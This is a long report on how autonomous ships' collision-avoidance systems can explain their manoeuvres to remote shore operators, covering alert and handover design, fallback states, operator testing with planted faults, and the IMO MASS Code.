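A safer design uses the language model only to interpret the question. If the operator asks "why not turn to port?", the model passes the request to the planner. The planner returns the costs and CPA of its best port turn, and a fixed template turns them into a sentence. Developers can test this design by changing one of the planner's weights until the main reason for its choice changes. If the answer stays the same, it does not faithfully reflect the planner's reasons.

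### Vibration and force feedback

The experiments described so far explained collision avoidance on screens, so most of the case for touch comes from other fields. In many aircraft, a device called a stick shaker vibrates the control column when the wing is close to stalling. Some cars vibrate the steering wheel when the driver drifts out of a lane. Both warnings work without the person looking at anything and don't compete with speech.

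They also rely on conditions that a remote operations centre often lacks. The pilot and the driver usually have their hands on the control, and the signal nearly always calls for the same response. A shore operator may be using a mouse, and the right response could be to approve the turn, stop it or slow the ship. The operator would feel a vibrating wristband or chair, but the vibration could do little more than prompt them to look at the screen.

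Even a simple left-right signal can confuse operators. In the example, a pulse on the operator's right could mean that the target is to starboard or that own ship will turn to starboard, and both are true. If the autonomous system were on the other ship, the danger would be to port but the planned turn would still be to starboard. A designer who uses direction therefore has to choose one meaning and train operators in it. Operators would also learn to ignore the signal if there were too many pulses, and on board they might not feel it above the engine's vibration.

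Force feedback pushes back through a lever or joystick and can carry more information than a pulse. If the operator took over and started to turn to port across the target's bow, the joystick could stiffen, giving a warning during the mistake that the operator wouldn't have to read. The German tug project's results with real control levers support using such levers, but don't show that adding force would help.

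The force could also push the operator towards the wrong action. If the system had missed the second ship, it would resist the correction the operator was trying to make. Any resistance would therefore have to be light enough to overcome easily. In Christensen and colleagues' system, the operator's joystick always took priority over the automation, and the draft MASS Code they cite required that a person be able to override the navigation system at any time.

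### One message in three forms

The table shows the same message for the two-ship example in three forms, based on an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute and speaking speed of 150. The spoken version has to name the ship, here "ship two", because the shore operator may be watching several.

| Form | Message | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart overlay | Own ship's track, north for 0.6 miles and then curving to 060°; the target's track to the west; dots every three minutes; "1.17" between the ships at nine minutes; "GW"; a countdown from 2:30 | Two tracks and three short labels | Why own ship must give way, and why it does not make a smaller turn |
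| Line of text | "Crossing: give way. Starboard to 060° in 2 min 30 s. Pass behind target, CPA 1.17 miles." | 17 words, about 4 seconds | Where the ships are, the shape of the turn and any other traffic |
| Spoken sentence | "Ship two is crossing and must give way. In two and a half minutes, it will turn to starboard, to zero six zero, and pass behind the target at one point two miles." | 33 words, about 13 seconds | The same as the text, and nothing remains to check afterwards |

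The spoken version takes three times as long as the text, and the two ships come about 140 metres closer while it plays. The time needed to understand the overlay depends on the traffic, so a designer would have to measure it with operators. All three forms leave out the reason for rejecting a 30° turn.

Giving the full message through screen, speech and touch at once would be worse than choosing one. An operator who had finished reading the text would have to listen to the same message for another nine seconds, or try to ignore it while studying the chart. The next table instead proposes a way to divide the content among the channels. The proposal still needs testing.

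| Channel | Content when the alert begins |
|---|---|
| Voice | "Ship two. Collision risk, starboard bow." |
| Chart | Both tracks with time marks, the predicted CPA and the countdown |
| Text beside the track | "Crossing: give way. 30° turn: CPA too small." |
| Camera picture | A thin box around the target |
| Touch | Nothing, unless the operator takes hold of the lever |

The spoken message takes less than three seconds, and the operator can turn to the screen while listening. The chart then shows what own ship will do, and the eight words beside the track explain the size of the turn, which the operator is likely to ask about. Only the target's position appears more than once, because the operator has to find the same ship on the chart and in the camera picture.

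Repeating on-screen information aloud is also worthwhile when something changes after the operator has started reading. If the target suddenly turned, the chart would show its new track, but an operator reading the text or watching the camera picture might miss it. The voice should then say "Ship two, target turning", which takes less than two seconds.

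## Alerting the operator and handing over control

When the spoken alert for ship two sounds, the operator may not have looked at that ship for 50 minutes. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, describes the routine that he and others planned for MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed cargo ships that ran from 2012 to 2015. On the open ocean, each operator would monitor six ships, spending ten minutes an hour on each. Fifty minutes before the alert in the example, the target was nearly 22 miles away, and the screen would have shown no sign of an encounter.

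### Losing track during quiet hours

Human-factors researchers call an operator in this position "out of the loop". Such an operator notices a problem late and needs longer to understand it. Porathe takes three causes from Endsley's work: people become less vigilant when automation works well, they watch passively instead of working things out, and they get poorer feedback than someone steering the ship. Better displays can improve the feedback, but the other two causes are harder to remove.

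The danger is greatest when the automation disengages at the same moment it alerts the operator. Porathe recalls Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation suddenly disengaged, leaving a relatively inexperienced pilot to fly by hand. He concludes that a ship's system must always have a plan of its own.

Direct evidence from ships points to a milder effect. Veitch and colleagues had participants monitor for either 5 or 30 minutes before an emergency. Monitoring time affected their boredom, but this had only minor effects on performance. But half an hour is much shorter than a night watch, and the participants knew that something was likely to happen.

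Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" and should have "ample time" and enough information to do so. The code gives no figure for "ample time", so the designer has to set one by comparing the time budget with measured response times.

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, suggests scheduling operators at different "readiness levels" during a shift. Each level has a maximum response time, which would be available to the ship's software. If the operator in the example were at a level that allowed five minutes to respond, the software could calculate that a four-minute time budget was too short. It would then have to alert the operator earlier or handle the situation without an answer.

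### The handover in order

The table shows the six steps of a handover for the two operators from the time budget section. Times are measured from the trigger, and the system plans to start turning the ship at 2:30.

| Step | What has happened by this time | Prompt operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system has predicted a CPA below the owner's limit and planned a turn | 0:00 | 0:00 |
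| Alert | The operator has noticed it | 0:20 | 0:45 |
| Summary | The operator has understood the encounter and the plan | 1:20 | 3:40 |
| Decision | The operator has accepted, changed or rejected the plan | 1:50 | 4:10 |
| Transfer | The operator's order has reached the ship | 2:05 | 4:50 |
| Confirmation | The ship's reply has reached the operator | 2:10 | 5:20 |

Operators spend the most time reading the summary, so improving how it is displayed can save the most time. The summary also has to stay current, because a slow operator is still reading it when the ship begins to turn.

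The system keeps control if the operator accepts its plan, but an operator who rejects it can pick another manoeuvre, order a heading and speed, or steer directly. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost their ship-handling skills can steer entirely by hand. He prefers that they order a heading and speed, or change the route by dragging points on the chart. As a last resort, the operator would press a button on top of a joystick to suspend the automation. Steering by joystick might work on a fast link, but with a delay of 30 seconds each way, the operator would wait a minute to see the effect of each movement.

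Confirmation of the operator's order is easy to leave out because the operator has already acted. The confirmation should repeat the order as the ship received it and state who now has control. The operator should then be able to tell from the measured heading whether the ship is following the order.

### Porathe's display

Porathe's "Quickly Getting into the Loop Display", or QGILD, is a screen that would open with the alert and always have the same layout. It is meant to show the situation at a glance, to show how the system interprets it and what it intends to do, and to give the operator simple ways to intervene.

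An icon at the top left shows the kind of problem. For a close encounter, it shows the other ship's type and size, and the side an officer on the bridge would see. A countdown, shown as a shrinking pie chart and a number, gives the time until the system acts. An eye-shaped symbol shows the visibility and whether it is day or night, with a separate version for fog in which Rule 19 applies. Wind and current appear around this symbol.

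The text gives the problem, the rule or checklist that applies, and the action the system is preparing. A button beside the action lets the operator carry it out at once. A map or camera view appears with the text. The screen border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

In the two-ship example, the icon would show a motor ship on the starboard bow, the countdown would start at 2:30, and the text would give Rule 15 and the turn to 060°. The button would help little, because the prompt operator's order arrives only 25 seconds before the planned turn, and starting the turn that much earlier adds about 0.07 miles to the CPA. It matters more to give the operator an equally obvious way to choose a different manoeuvre. In an interface Porathe shows, proposed for a small ferry in Trondheim, the operator overrides the system's choice by clicking on another track. The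 chosen track is solid green, others that comply with the COLREGs are dashed green, and those that do not are yellow or red.

Porathe's sample QGILD shows a harder case. A ship on the port side should give way but has not, and the system will act in 36 seconds. After five seconds of link delay and 15 seconds to notice the alert, the operator would have 16 seconds to understand the encounter, compared with 60 in the prompt case. That is enough time to inform the operator but realistically too little to ask for a decision, and it conflicts with Porathe's own principle that operators should be asked only for decisions one to ten minutes ahead.

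Porathe acknowledges that no screen opens if the software has missed a ship, and that the operator loses time on the wrong summary if the software has misjudged the encounter.

### A copy of the ship's software ashore

Porathe's second idea, mentioned in the time budget section, is a copy of the ship's software that simulates the ship during short breaks in the link. The copy receives the same inputs as the software on board until the link fails, so it should reach the same decisions. During the break, it might still receive the AIS positions of some ships through other vessels or coastal stations. On the QGILD, the message "Communication outage" would mean that the operator was now watching the copy.

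The simulated copy will miss any event after the break that only the ship's own sensors can detect. If the target turned 30° just as the link failed and the copy received no AIS from it, the copy would show it about a quarter of a mile from its true position after two minutes. By then, the real ship might have changed its plan. The picture therefore needs to be unmistakably marked as simulated, with a clock showing the time since the last real data. The ship could also send each decision ashore while the link works, so that the centre could compare it with the copy's. If the decisions differed before the break, the operator should not rely on the copy during it.

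Porathe reports no tests of these ideas on operators. The QGILD is a first sketch, the software copy comes from desk research, and the readiness levels appear in a concept paper. The poorer results without decision support in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues favour giving operators some help at takeover, but do not show that this layout is the right help. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* reports an earlier study in which six people supervised simulated cargo ships from a prototype shore station. It found that human-factor problems could remain even when every technical component was assumed to be reliable.

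### Waiting for approval or acting unless stopped

A system can propose a turn and wait for the operator's approval, or announce the turn and carry it out unless the operator objects. The difference matters most when the operator says nothing. The table shows what happens in the example if the operator is silent for six minutes.

| | Waits for approval | Acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At 2:30 | Holds course to the north | Starts turning to 060° |
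| At 6:00 | Still heading north, 2.0 miles from the target | On 060°, 1.8 miles from the target |
| CPA if the operator approves the 60° turn at 6:00 | 0.56 miles | 1.17 miles; the turn is complete |
| CPA if the operator only begins to respond at 6:00 | 0.20 miles | 1.17 miles |
| CPA if the operator never responds | 0.14 miles | 1.17 miles |

The third row assumes that the approval takes effect immediately. In the fourth, the operator takes 115 seconds, as in the prompt case, and the link adds another five seconds. The approved turn therefore starts at eight minutes and achieves barely more than not turning at all.

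If the operator does not respond, a system that waits for approval will take no avoiding action. A system that acts unless stopped will still manoeuvre, but the ship's safety then depends on its software. For example, if the sensors have missed the second ship described in the time budget section, the automatic turn takes own ship within 0.1 miles of it. Acting unless stopped is therefore the better default only if the system's avoiding manoeuvres are usually safer than holding course. A system that does not meet that standard should not be used to avoid traffic when nobody is on the bridge.

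Porathe prefers that the ship act without waiting for approval, because the operator may be busy or the link may have failed. IMO's code seems to allow this. It requires the master to approve changes to the voyage plan, but requires only an alert when circumstances force the ship to deviate from the plan, which probably covers an avoiding turn. Approval still makes sense for decisions that can wait, such as a new route around bad weather, and for any manoeuvre that departs from the collision-avoidance rules by agreement with another ship.

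A designer who lets the operator stop a manoeuvre also has to define what "stop" means. The slow operator's objection reaches the ship at 4:50, when it has already turned to 047°. CPA is 0.96 miles if own ship then holds that heading, but only 0.26 miles if it turns back to north. The button should therefore be labelled "hold present heading", and the display should show the resulting CPA before the operator presses it.

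### The fallback manoeuvre

IMO's code requires a ship to have at least one fallback state, a predefined condition that it enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. This can happen when the radar fails or fog takes the ship outside its design limits. The ship reaches the fallback state through a fallback manoeuvre and should notify its operators when it enters that state. An unanswered alert in the example does not call for a fallback, because the system is still within its limits and has a good plan.

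Stopping is the simplest fallback, and the MUNIN project chose it for a ship that loses contact with the shore. But a loaded ship cannot stop quickly. Suppose own ship loses speed steadily and needs ten minutes and 1.25 miles to stop from 15 knots. A failure triggers the stop after it has held its course for eight minutes. Own ship would have passed 0.14 miles from the target if it had kept its speed, but it now reaches the target's track four minutes after the failure, at exactly the moment the target does. A slowing ship also steers less well because less water flows past its rudder, and any ship following behind has to avoid it.

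A sudden turn has its own risks. In Porathe's sample display, the suggested manoeuvre is a full circle to starboard, which would take 18 minutes at 20° per minute and need a clear area 1.4 miles across. A busy strait may not have that much space, and the officers of nearby ships could not tell where the turn would end.

A protective stop can endanger a ship, as happened to the cruise ship *Viking Sky* in March 2019. The automation shut down its diesel generators because of low lubricating-oil pressure, and the ship lost propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast. It had 1,373 people on board and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restored power. Sheltered water was about half an hour away. Porathe argues that the crew should have had a button marked "Defer engine shutdown", even at the risk of ruining the engines. He wrote before the final investigation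 report, so the cause he gives is provisional, but the shutdown protected the machinery when the ship needed power.

Porathe therefore replaces the automatic stop with a "minimum risk condition", which depends on where the ship is and what is around it. Under IMO's code, avoiding action similarly should not create another intolerable risk. In the example, if something failed during the turn, a sound fallback would be to complete the turn and pass behind the target before slowing down. The software should check whether stopping would cause a collision, as it does for any other manoeuvre, and have the result ready before a failure, because the sensors needed for the check may be the ones that fail.

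### Late alerts, queues and lost links

An alert set to give several minutes' warning can still come too late if the system does not start tracking the other ship in time. In 2017, the tanker *Alnic MC* collided with the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in the Singapore Strait. According to the official Singaporean investigation, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), one of the tanker's radars was set to warn of any tracked ship due to pass within three miles in the next 12 minutes, but it began to track the destroyer less than two minutes before the collision. The tanker's master did not turn, partly because a turn could have created another dangerous encounter with ships close by.

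Software can detect a late alert by comparing the time budget with the operator's expected response time. If the budget is shorter, the system should act at once and report what it is doing instead of asking the operator a question. It should also track new targets automatically and give a separate warning when it cannot track a nearby one, since no CPA setting can help with an untracked ship.

When several ships alert one operator at once, the operator can handle them all only if the total response time fits within the deadline of the last alert. In the prompt case, the operator has 245 seconds and needs 115 to respond to one alert. Two identical alerts from two ships would take 230 seconds, so the operator could just handle both, but a third would raise the total to 345. In the slow case, the operator cannot handle even one alert in time. Veitch and colleagues found poorer performance with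 three vessels than with one, so the real limit may be lower than this calculation suggests.

The queue should rank ships by time left, shortest first, rather than by when they called. Under IMO's code, a station handling several ships should group alerts by ship and let the operator pass selected ships to another station. The centre should offer that transfer as soon as the sum exceeds the limit, because the operator taking over also needs time to understand the encounter. Any ship still waiting for an answer must be able to act without one.

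When alarms are not ranked by priority, crews can acknowledge them without acting on them. Porathe reports that the generators on the *Viking Sky* registered 18 low oil-level alarms between five and nine o'clock on the morning of the ship's accident. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. The generators began to shut down that afternoon. Repeated acknowledgement without any other action is a sign that the crew has come to treat an alarm as noise.

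Under IMO's code, a situation should trigger no more than one alert where practicable, and high-priority alerts should be as few as possible. The 18 alarms would then have been one alert about an oil level that kept falling below its limit, and its priority would have risen as the weather worsened. For collision avoidance, priority should depend on how much time is left and what will happen if nobody responds. A close encounter that the system is already resolving can trigger a warning. The warning should become an alarm if the ship fails to turn or has no safe manoeuvre.

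The operator may not notice a lost link, because the last picture can stay on the screen. On board, the software receives no objection and cannot distinguish agreement from a message that never arrived. The ship and the centre should therefore exchange a short signal every second or so, and each should raise an alert when several in a row are missing. The ship then continues its announced manoeuvre, and the centre switches to its copy of the software, if it has one.

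Old orders can also be dangerous when the link returns. For example, an order to hold course sent at minute two might be delayed by a link failure until minute six, when holding course may no longer be safe. Each order should carry an expiry time, after which the ship rejects it and reports the rejection. The operator also needs a short list of what the ship did while the link was down.

### Who has control: the USS *John S. McCain*

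The most basic failure is not knowing who is steering. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the *John S. McCain* was overtaking the *Alnic MC* in calm weather. The commanding officer noticed the helmsman struggling to hold the course and adjust the throttles at the same time, so he ordered the crew to move control of the propellers to a neighbouring console, the lee helm, and leave the steering where it was.

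During the change, a crew member unintentionally moved the steering to the lee helm as well, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, and at about 05:21 he reported a loss of steering. Steering was available throughout, but it was controlled from the lee helm.

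The confusion then grew, according to the Singaporean report. The commanding officer ordered a lower speed, but at first only the port engine's setting dropped sharply, and the uneven thrust helped turn the ship to port, towards the tanker. At about 05:23, an emergency steering position at the stern had control. The helmsman took it back about 15 seconds later, but the crew at the stern then took it again and tested the steering by putting the rudder 33° to port. The ships collided just before 05:24, less than three minutes after the helmsman's report. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

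The steering was in a backup mode in which any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. The NTSB found that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. It also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely and that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. In its view, changing the set-up so close to other ships added to the risk.

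The helmsman's case involved no autonomous system, and everyone was on the same ship. In remote operation, control could lie with the software, one or more operators ashore or perhaps a crew on board, and these people cannot see what the others are doing at the controls. As in the helmsman's case, control is in doubt when the ship does not follow an order and no fault is reported. In the example, an operator who ordered 060° and saw own ship hold 000° would have to find out whether the rudder had failed or the order had come from a station without control.

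Every station should show the current controller's name next to the measured heading, with separate entries for steering and engines. For a routine transfer of control, one side should have to request it and the other accept it, and the system should advise against starting one during a close encounter. Ramidi also wants companies to decide in advance who may override the automation.

In an emergency, operators cannot always wait for a handover to be accepted. IMO's code requires an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, and the destroyer's backup mode was close to this. An override can stay that fast and still trigger a sound and a message at the station that has just lost control. On the *John S. McCain*, the helmsman would have known from the message "Steering now at lee helm" that his wheel no longer steered the ship.

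## Testing the interface and getting it approved

A message that names the station in control helps only if the operator reads it and acts on it in time. A test therefore has to show that operators let good manoeuvres go ahead and stop bad ones before the time budget runs out, which can't be learned by asking them whether they like the display. Few of the experiments described so far tested this on ships. Jose and colleagues' four officers could pause the video, and the 34 navigators only interpreted the system's plans.

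### What to measure

SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, measures what a participant knows at a given moment. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data. In the two-ship example, a level 1 question could be where the target is, a level 2 question which ship must give way, and a level 3 question whether own ship will pass ahead of the target or behind it. The experimenter should also ask about the software, for instance which course it will steer next and which sensors it is using. A freeze gives participants more time to think than they would have at sea, so the experimenter should measure response times in separate, uninterrupted runs.

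The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a workload questionnaire. After a run, the participant rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and the six ratings combine into one score. A low score is hard to interpret alone, because an operator who approves everything without reading it also has little work to do.

Time to understand runs from when the alert appears until the participant can correctly state what the autonomous ship will do and why. If participants only press a button when they feel ready, someone who confidently misreads the alert is recorded as having understood it quickly. The experimenter therefore has to ask a question after the button press and report wrong answers separately. Rødseth and colleagues' approval test uses the longest time.

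The last measure covers both the share of sound manoeuvres that operators let through and the share of faulty ones they stop in time. The second share reveals over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, so an experiment can measure it only if the system is sometimes wrong.

### A trial with planted faults

The table shows one sound version of the two-ship example and three faulty ones. In each, own ship starts its turn two and a half minutes after the alert and turns at 20° per minute.

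| Encounter | What the screen shows | What is true | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | Turn to 060°, CPA 1.17 miles | The same | Accept |
| Wrong rule | Turn to 330°, CPA 0.91 miles | Own ship would cross ahead of the target, contrary to Rule 15 | Reject and turn to starboard |
| Wrong course | Turn to 030°, CPA 0.92 miles | The system relies on a faulty AIS course of 278°; the target steers 270°, and CPA will be 0.62 miles | Reject and turn further |
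| Missed target | Turn to 060°, CPA 1.17 miles | A drifting boat, 30 metres long, lies on the planned track | Reject; a turn to 090° clears the boat by 0.4 miles and the target by 1.46 |

All three faulty plans show a CPA above the owner's limit of about 0.9 miles, so a participant who checks only that figure will accept every one. Each fault must still be visible on the interface, or participants could only guess that it was there. In one plan, the track to 330° visibly passes ahead of the target. In another, the radar and AIS symbols for the target point 8° apart. In the third, the boat is about 14 pixels wide in the starboard camera's picture and has no box around it.

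The participant's order must reach the ship within 2 minutes 30 seconds of the trigger to prevent the turn altogether. With a five-second delay each way, the participant has 140 seconds to send it after the alert appears. A later order may still work, particularly for the boat, which own ship would not reach for nine and a half minutes. The simulator should therefore carry out whatever the participant orders and record how close own ship comes to every other vessel. This also identifies participants who rightly reject a plan but then choose something worse.

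In some runs, the system should miss the main target. No alert would sound, so the participant would have to notice the target during ordinary monitoring, and testers would have to time the response from when the encounter met the conditions for an alert.

Participants will soon recognise the example if it always looks the same. Rotating the whole encounter changes the compass headings and bearings but not the vessels' duties. A mirror image would make own ship the stand-on vessel, so it belongs in the trial only as a separate case.

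### How overall agreement hides over-reliance

Suppose 20 navigators see only the planned route, and 20 others also see the reasons for it. Each navigator judges 18 sound plans and 2 faulty ones. All the counts below are invented.

| | Route only | Route with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted | 352 of 360 | 328 of 360 |
| Faulty plans rejected in time | 10 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Faulty plans rejected too late | 2 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
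| Faulty plans never rejected | 28 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 83.5% |
| Correct decisions overall | 90.5% | 88.5% |

The display without reasons does better on both totals, although its users failed to stop three out of four faulty plans. Someone who accepted every plan without looking would score 90%, because 90% of the plans were sound. An approving authority should therefore ask for the first two rows separately and give little weight to the last two.

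In the eight late rejections, the navigators found the fault but ran out of time, so the designer could shorten the text or sound the alert earlier. The six faults that nobody rejected need a different remedy, because either the display did not show the fault or the navigators did not look.

Operators could also catch more faults just because a display makes them suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can separate suspicion from skill. If the reasons had only made the second group more suspicious, it would have stopped about 20 faults in time, given its 32 mistaken rejections. It stopped 26, so in this invented case the reasons helped the group tell good plans from bad.

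Mistaken rejections are still a drawback. At sea, faults should be far rarer than one in ten. In 1,000 encounters with one fault, the second group would reject about 89 sound manoeuvres and the first about 22. Whether that is acceptable depends on what operators do next. An operator who rejects a good turn and orders another good one loses little, but one who hesitates after the rejection may end up half a mile closer to the target. The recorded passing distances would show which happens more often.

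Trials also overstate how well operators catch faults, because faults are rare in service and someone who has already met one planted fault will look for the next. The most realistic result is a participant's response to their first fault after a long run of sound plans. Each person can provide only one such result, which limits what a small trial can prove. If an authority wanted 95% confidence that operators stop at least nine faults in ten, 29 people would all have to stop their first fault.

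### A survey in which the advice was always right

Most research on seafarers' trust has been far more limited than such a trial. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed people connected with the Antwerp Maritime Academy about a collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 reported more than six years at sea.

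The participants imagined they were the master, arriving on the bridge after an officer had called them late to an unclear encounter. They looked at still images of the ECDIS and AIS, described what worried them and said what they would do. Then they saw the same images again with the assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The first scenario was a clear encounter, and the second was an ambiguous one with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

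Trust hardly differed between the two scenarios (p = 0.936, not statistically significant). Participants tended to disagree that the assistant was suspicious or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. They also tended to disagree that they had changed their intended action after seeing the assistant, though slightly less strongly in the ambiguous scenario.

The assistant always showed the correct decision, and the participants' own decisions mostly matched the expected ones before they saw it. They had little reason to change their minds, so keeping their decisions doesn't show healthy independence. Stable trust can't count as a success here either, because nothing happened that should have lowered it. Unchanged trust would have been alarming if the assistant had recommended crossing ahead of a target.

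The written comments are more useful to a designer. Participants thought the assistant could save time, support situation awareness and give young officers confidence. They also feared that an officer would "stop thinking by himself", that juniors would never learn to judge traffic, and that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would produce wrong advice. Some doubted that the assistant could cope with a sequence of encounters. These are opinions about a system that nobody had used at sea, but they provide a good list of faults to introduce deliberately in tests.

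Jirak and colleagues also found that answers to their eight statements about explanations fell into three separate groups, so a single score for "explanation quality" could fail to distinguish, say, an output that is easy to understand from one that nobody would act on. They acknowledge that still images may have made the encounters less realistic, and more than half of the people who opened the survey dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

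### An aid that was sometimes wrong

Evidence on bad advice has to come from studies not set on a ship's bridge. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) recruited 128 people online and analysed the results of 126. Each participant steered one ship among six others on a simplified radar screen. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it. The participant moved step by step, watched how the others responded, and then had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour. About a quarter of all the ships' moves were random, which made the pattern hard to see.

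The experiment had eight rounds without help, sixteen with an automated aid and two more without it. The aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile and was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves the ship had spent shadowing them.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |
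| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Correct once the aid was gone | 39% | 50% |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The reasons did not improve accuracy in the aided rounds either. With the aid, participants were right 75% of the time, about 25 percentage points better than before but worse than the aid alone. They relied on the aid both too much and too little, following 71% of its wrong recommendations and, the figures imply, overruling roughly one in ten of its correct ones.

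A trust questionnaire would have favoured the version with reasons, although that version did not clearly improve performance. The reasons may not have helped because the aid based them on the same count of moves as its recommendations. When it chose the wrong ship, the reason described that ship's apparently suspicious behaviour. Similarly, a collision avoidance system that relies on a faulty AIS course will produce an equally convincing CPA. Patton and colleagues suggest other causes, including that remembering the ships' movements left participants little capacity to use the reasons.

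After the aid disappeared, accuracy fell below its level in the first eight rounds, even though participants had by then practised far longer. This drop is relevant to the fear that operators will lose skill, but there were only two final rounds, and the participants were beginners who had never mastered the task. The result is better evidence that people learn little while relying on an aid than that experienced navigators forget what they know.

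Both possibilities matter for a shore centre, which may employ veteran seafarers now and people with little time at sea later. A company could test for them by having operators handle a few simulated encounters without the system before they start work, and again every few months. The company can safely plant faults in a simulator that runs on the same console, but doing so in a real ship's live system would be reckless. Operators need not know in advance which session will contain a fault.

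### What the MASS Code requires of explanations

For most merchant ships, the government of the state whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation acting for it, decides whether results like these are good enough. Since 1 July 2026 these authorities have been able to use a common text, the voluntary MASS Code, which the IMO's safety committee adopted at the session that ended on 22 May. The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to U.S. Coast Guard (2026), although the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. It does not cover passenger ferries such as the *Olympia Dream Seto*.

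The Code is goal-based, so it sets aims and lets the designer choose how to meet them. The table summarises the provisions of IMO's text most directly relevant to explanations.

| Subject | What the Code calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Software that is transparent and explainable in all its decision-making | Whether the operator must see a reason during the encounter |
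| Information for the operator | Accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, with a means to verify what the system is doing | Which items to show, in what order and form |
| Alerts | Enough information to understand the consequences and determine a response; the cause available on request | How long before the deadline the alert must come |
| Taking over | Control within a time that minimises risk | The number of minutes or seconds |
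| Validation | Remote operators take an active part in realistic scenarios before certification | How many operators, whether the system gives faulty advice, and the pass mark |

The stated purpose of the provision on explainability is that "relevant personnel" understand the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with methods and data sources that others can audit. A developer could argue that a good manual and a training course achieve this. Other provisions more strongly support showing a reason on the screen, because under them operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate and intervene. An operator who sees a turn to 330° with an acceptable CPA and no mention of Rule 15 can hardly verify the decision in four minutes.

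The Code is more concrete about alerts. A sound should guide the operator to the station responsible for the function. An alarm about a dangerous target should appear where the collision avoidance function is, and only the operator in charge of that task should be able to acknowledge it. The master should receive alerts at all times. An abnormal situation that affects more than one autonomous ship should count as an alarm. The system should also warn the operator when a critical function is about to leave its design limits. This supports showing "visibility 8 miles, minimum 3" before the fog arrives. According to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, the committee also approved a new Code on Alerts and Indicators in 2025, so designers may have a further document to consult.

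The Code's provisions for remote operations centres address the confusion that led to the *John S. McCain* collision. Under the Code, it should not be possible to control the ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should clearly indicate where control lies. Operators should also know which systems they can control and the state of the link. However, the Code does not specify how the display should show this information or how quickly an operator must be able to find it.

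### The master's responsibility

Every ship under the Code has a human master, who remains responsible for its safe operation no matter how much of the work software does. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* stresses that the master may be ashore. However, the master must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time.

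In the two-ship example, own ship turns whether or not anyone understands why. If the turn is a mistake, the responsible person may be a master who was asleep or dealing with another ship. The Code requires that the master have the means to intervene, and that a new master have enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking command. It permits one master per ship but does not, in its chapter on manning, limit the number of ships per master. A company would have to show that the master's workload allows the response times in its application.

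Under the chapter on training, remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers, with extra training in remote operation. But an authority may accept remote work in place of sea service when an operator renews a certificate. An operator could then keep a navigator's certificate even if years of watching software avoid other ships have weakened their own ability to do it. An authority that accepts remote work could reasonably ask for evidence that the operator has also avoided some ships without the software.

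### Getting approval

Approval under the Code has five stages: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant writes a concept of operations, which describes how the ship will work. The applicant also assesses the risks and agrees with the authority on the criteria for judging the results. The basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A provisional certificate can allow the ship to sail during the testing stage, for a set period and in a set area.

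This process doesn't require a trial with planted faults, but one would fit well in the agreed criteria. An applicant could propose, for example, that every operator respond to an alert within 245 seconds and that 29 operators each stop their first faulty manoeuvre. The authority could then debate those numbers instead of whether the display looks clear. Comparison with a conventional ship is harder because nobody has a matching figure for how often bridge officers correct one another's mistakes. A designer might have to run the same encounters with a crew on a simulated bridge to get one.

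An approved display may need to be reassessed when the system or the way it is used changes. Under the Code, changes to hardware, software or working methods call for a review of the concept of operations, and major software changes may require another survey. IMO gives the example of a centre approved for one ship. If the company adds a second, the authority may need to review its assumptions. Changes to the wording of explanations should be reviewed just as carefully, because a few more seconds of reading can make an operator's correct rejection come too late.

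Classification societies such as DNV, which set technical standards for ships, often do this work on a government's behalf. Their association, IACS (2026), reports that it contributed terminology, definitions and technical advice to the Code. The IACS requirements that the Code refers to cover computer systems and their cyber security, so they do not specify what an operator should read about an avoiding turn. Individual societies' rules may go further, but an applicant cannot assume that a certificate for the computer covers the explanation it displays.

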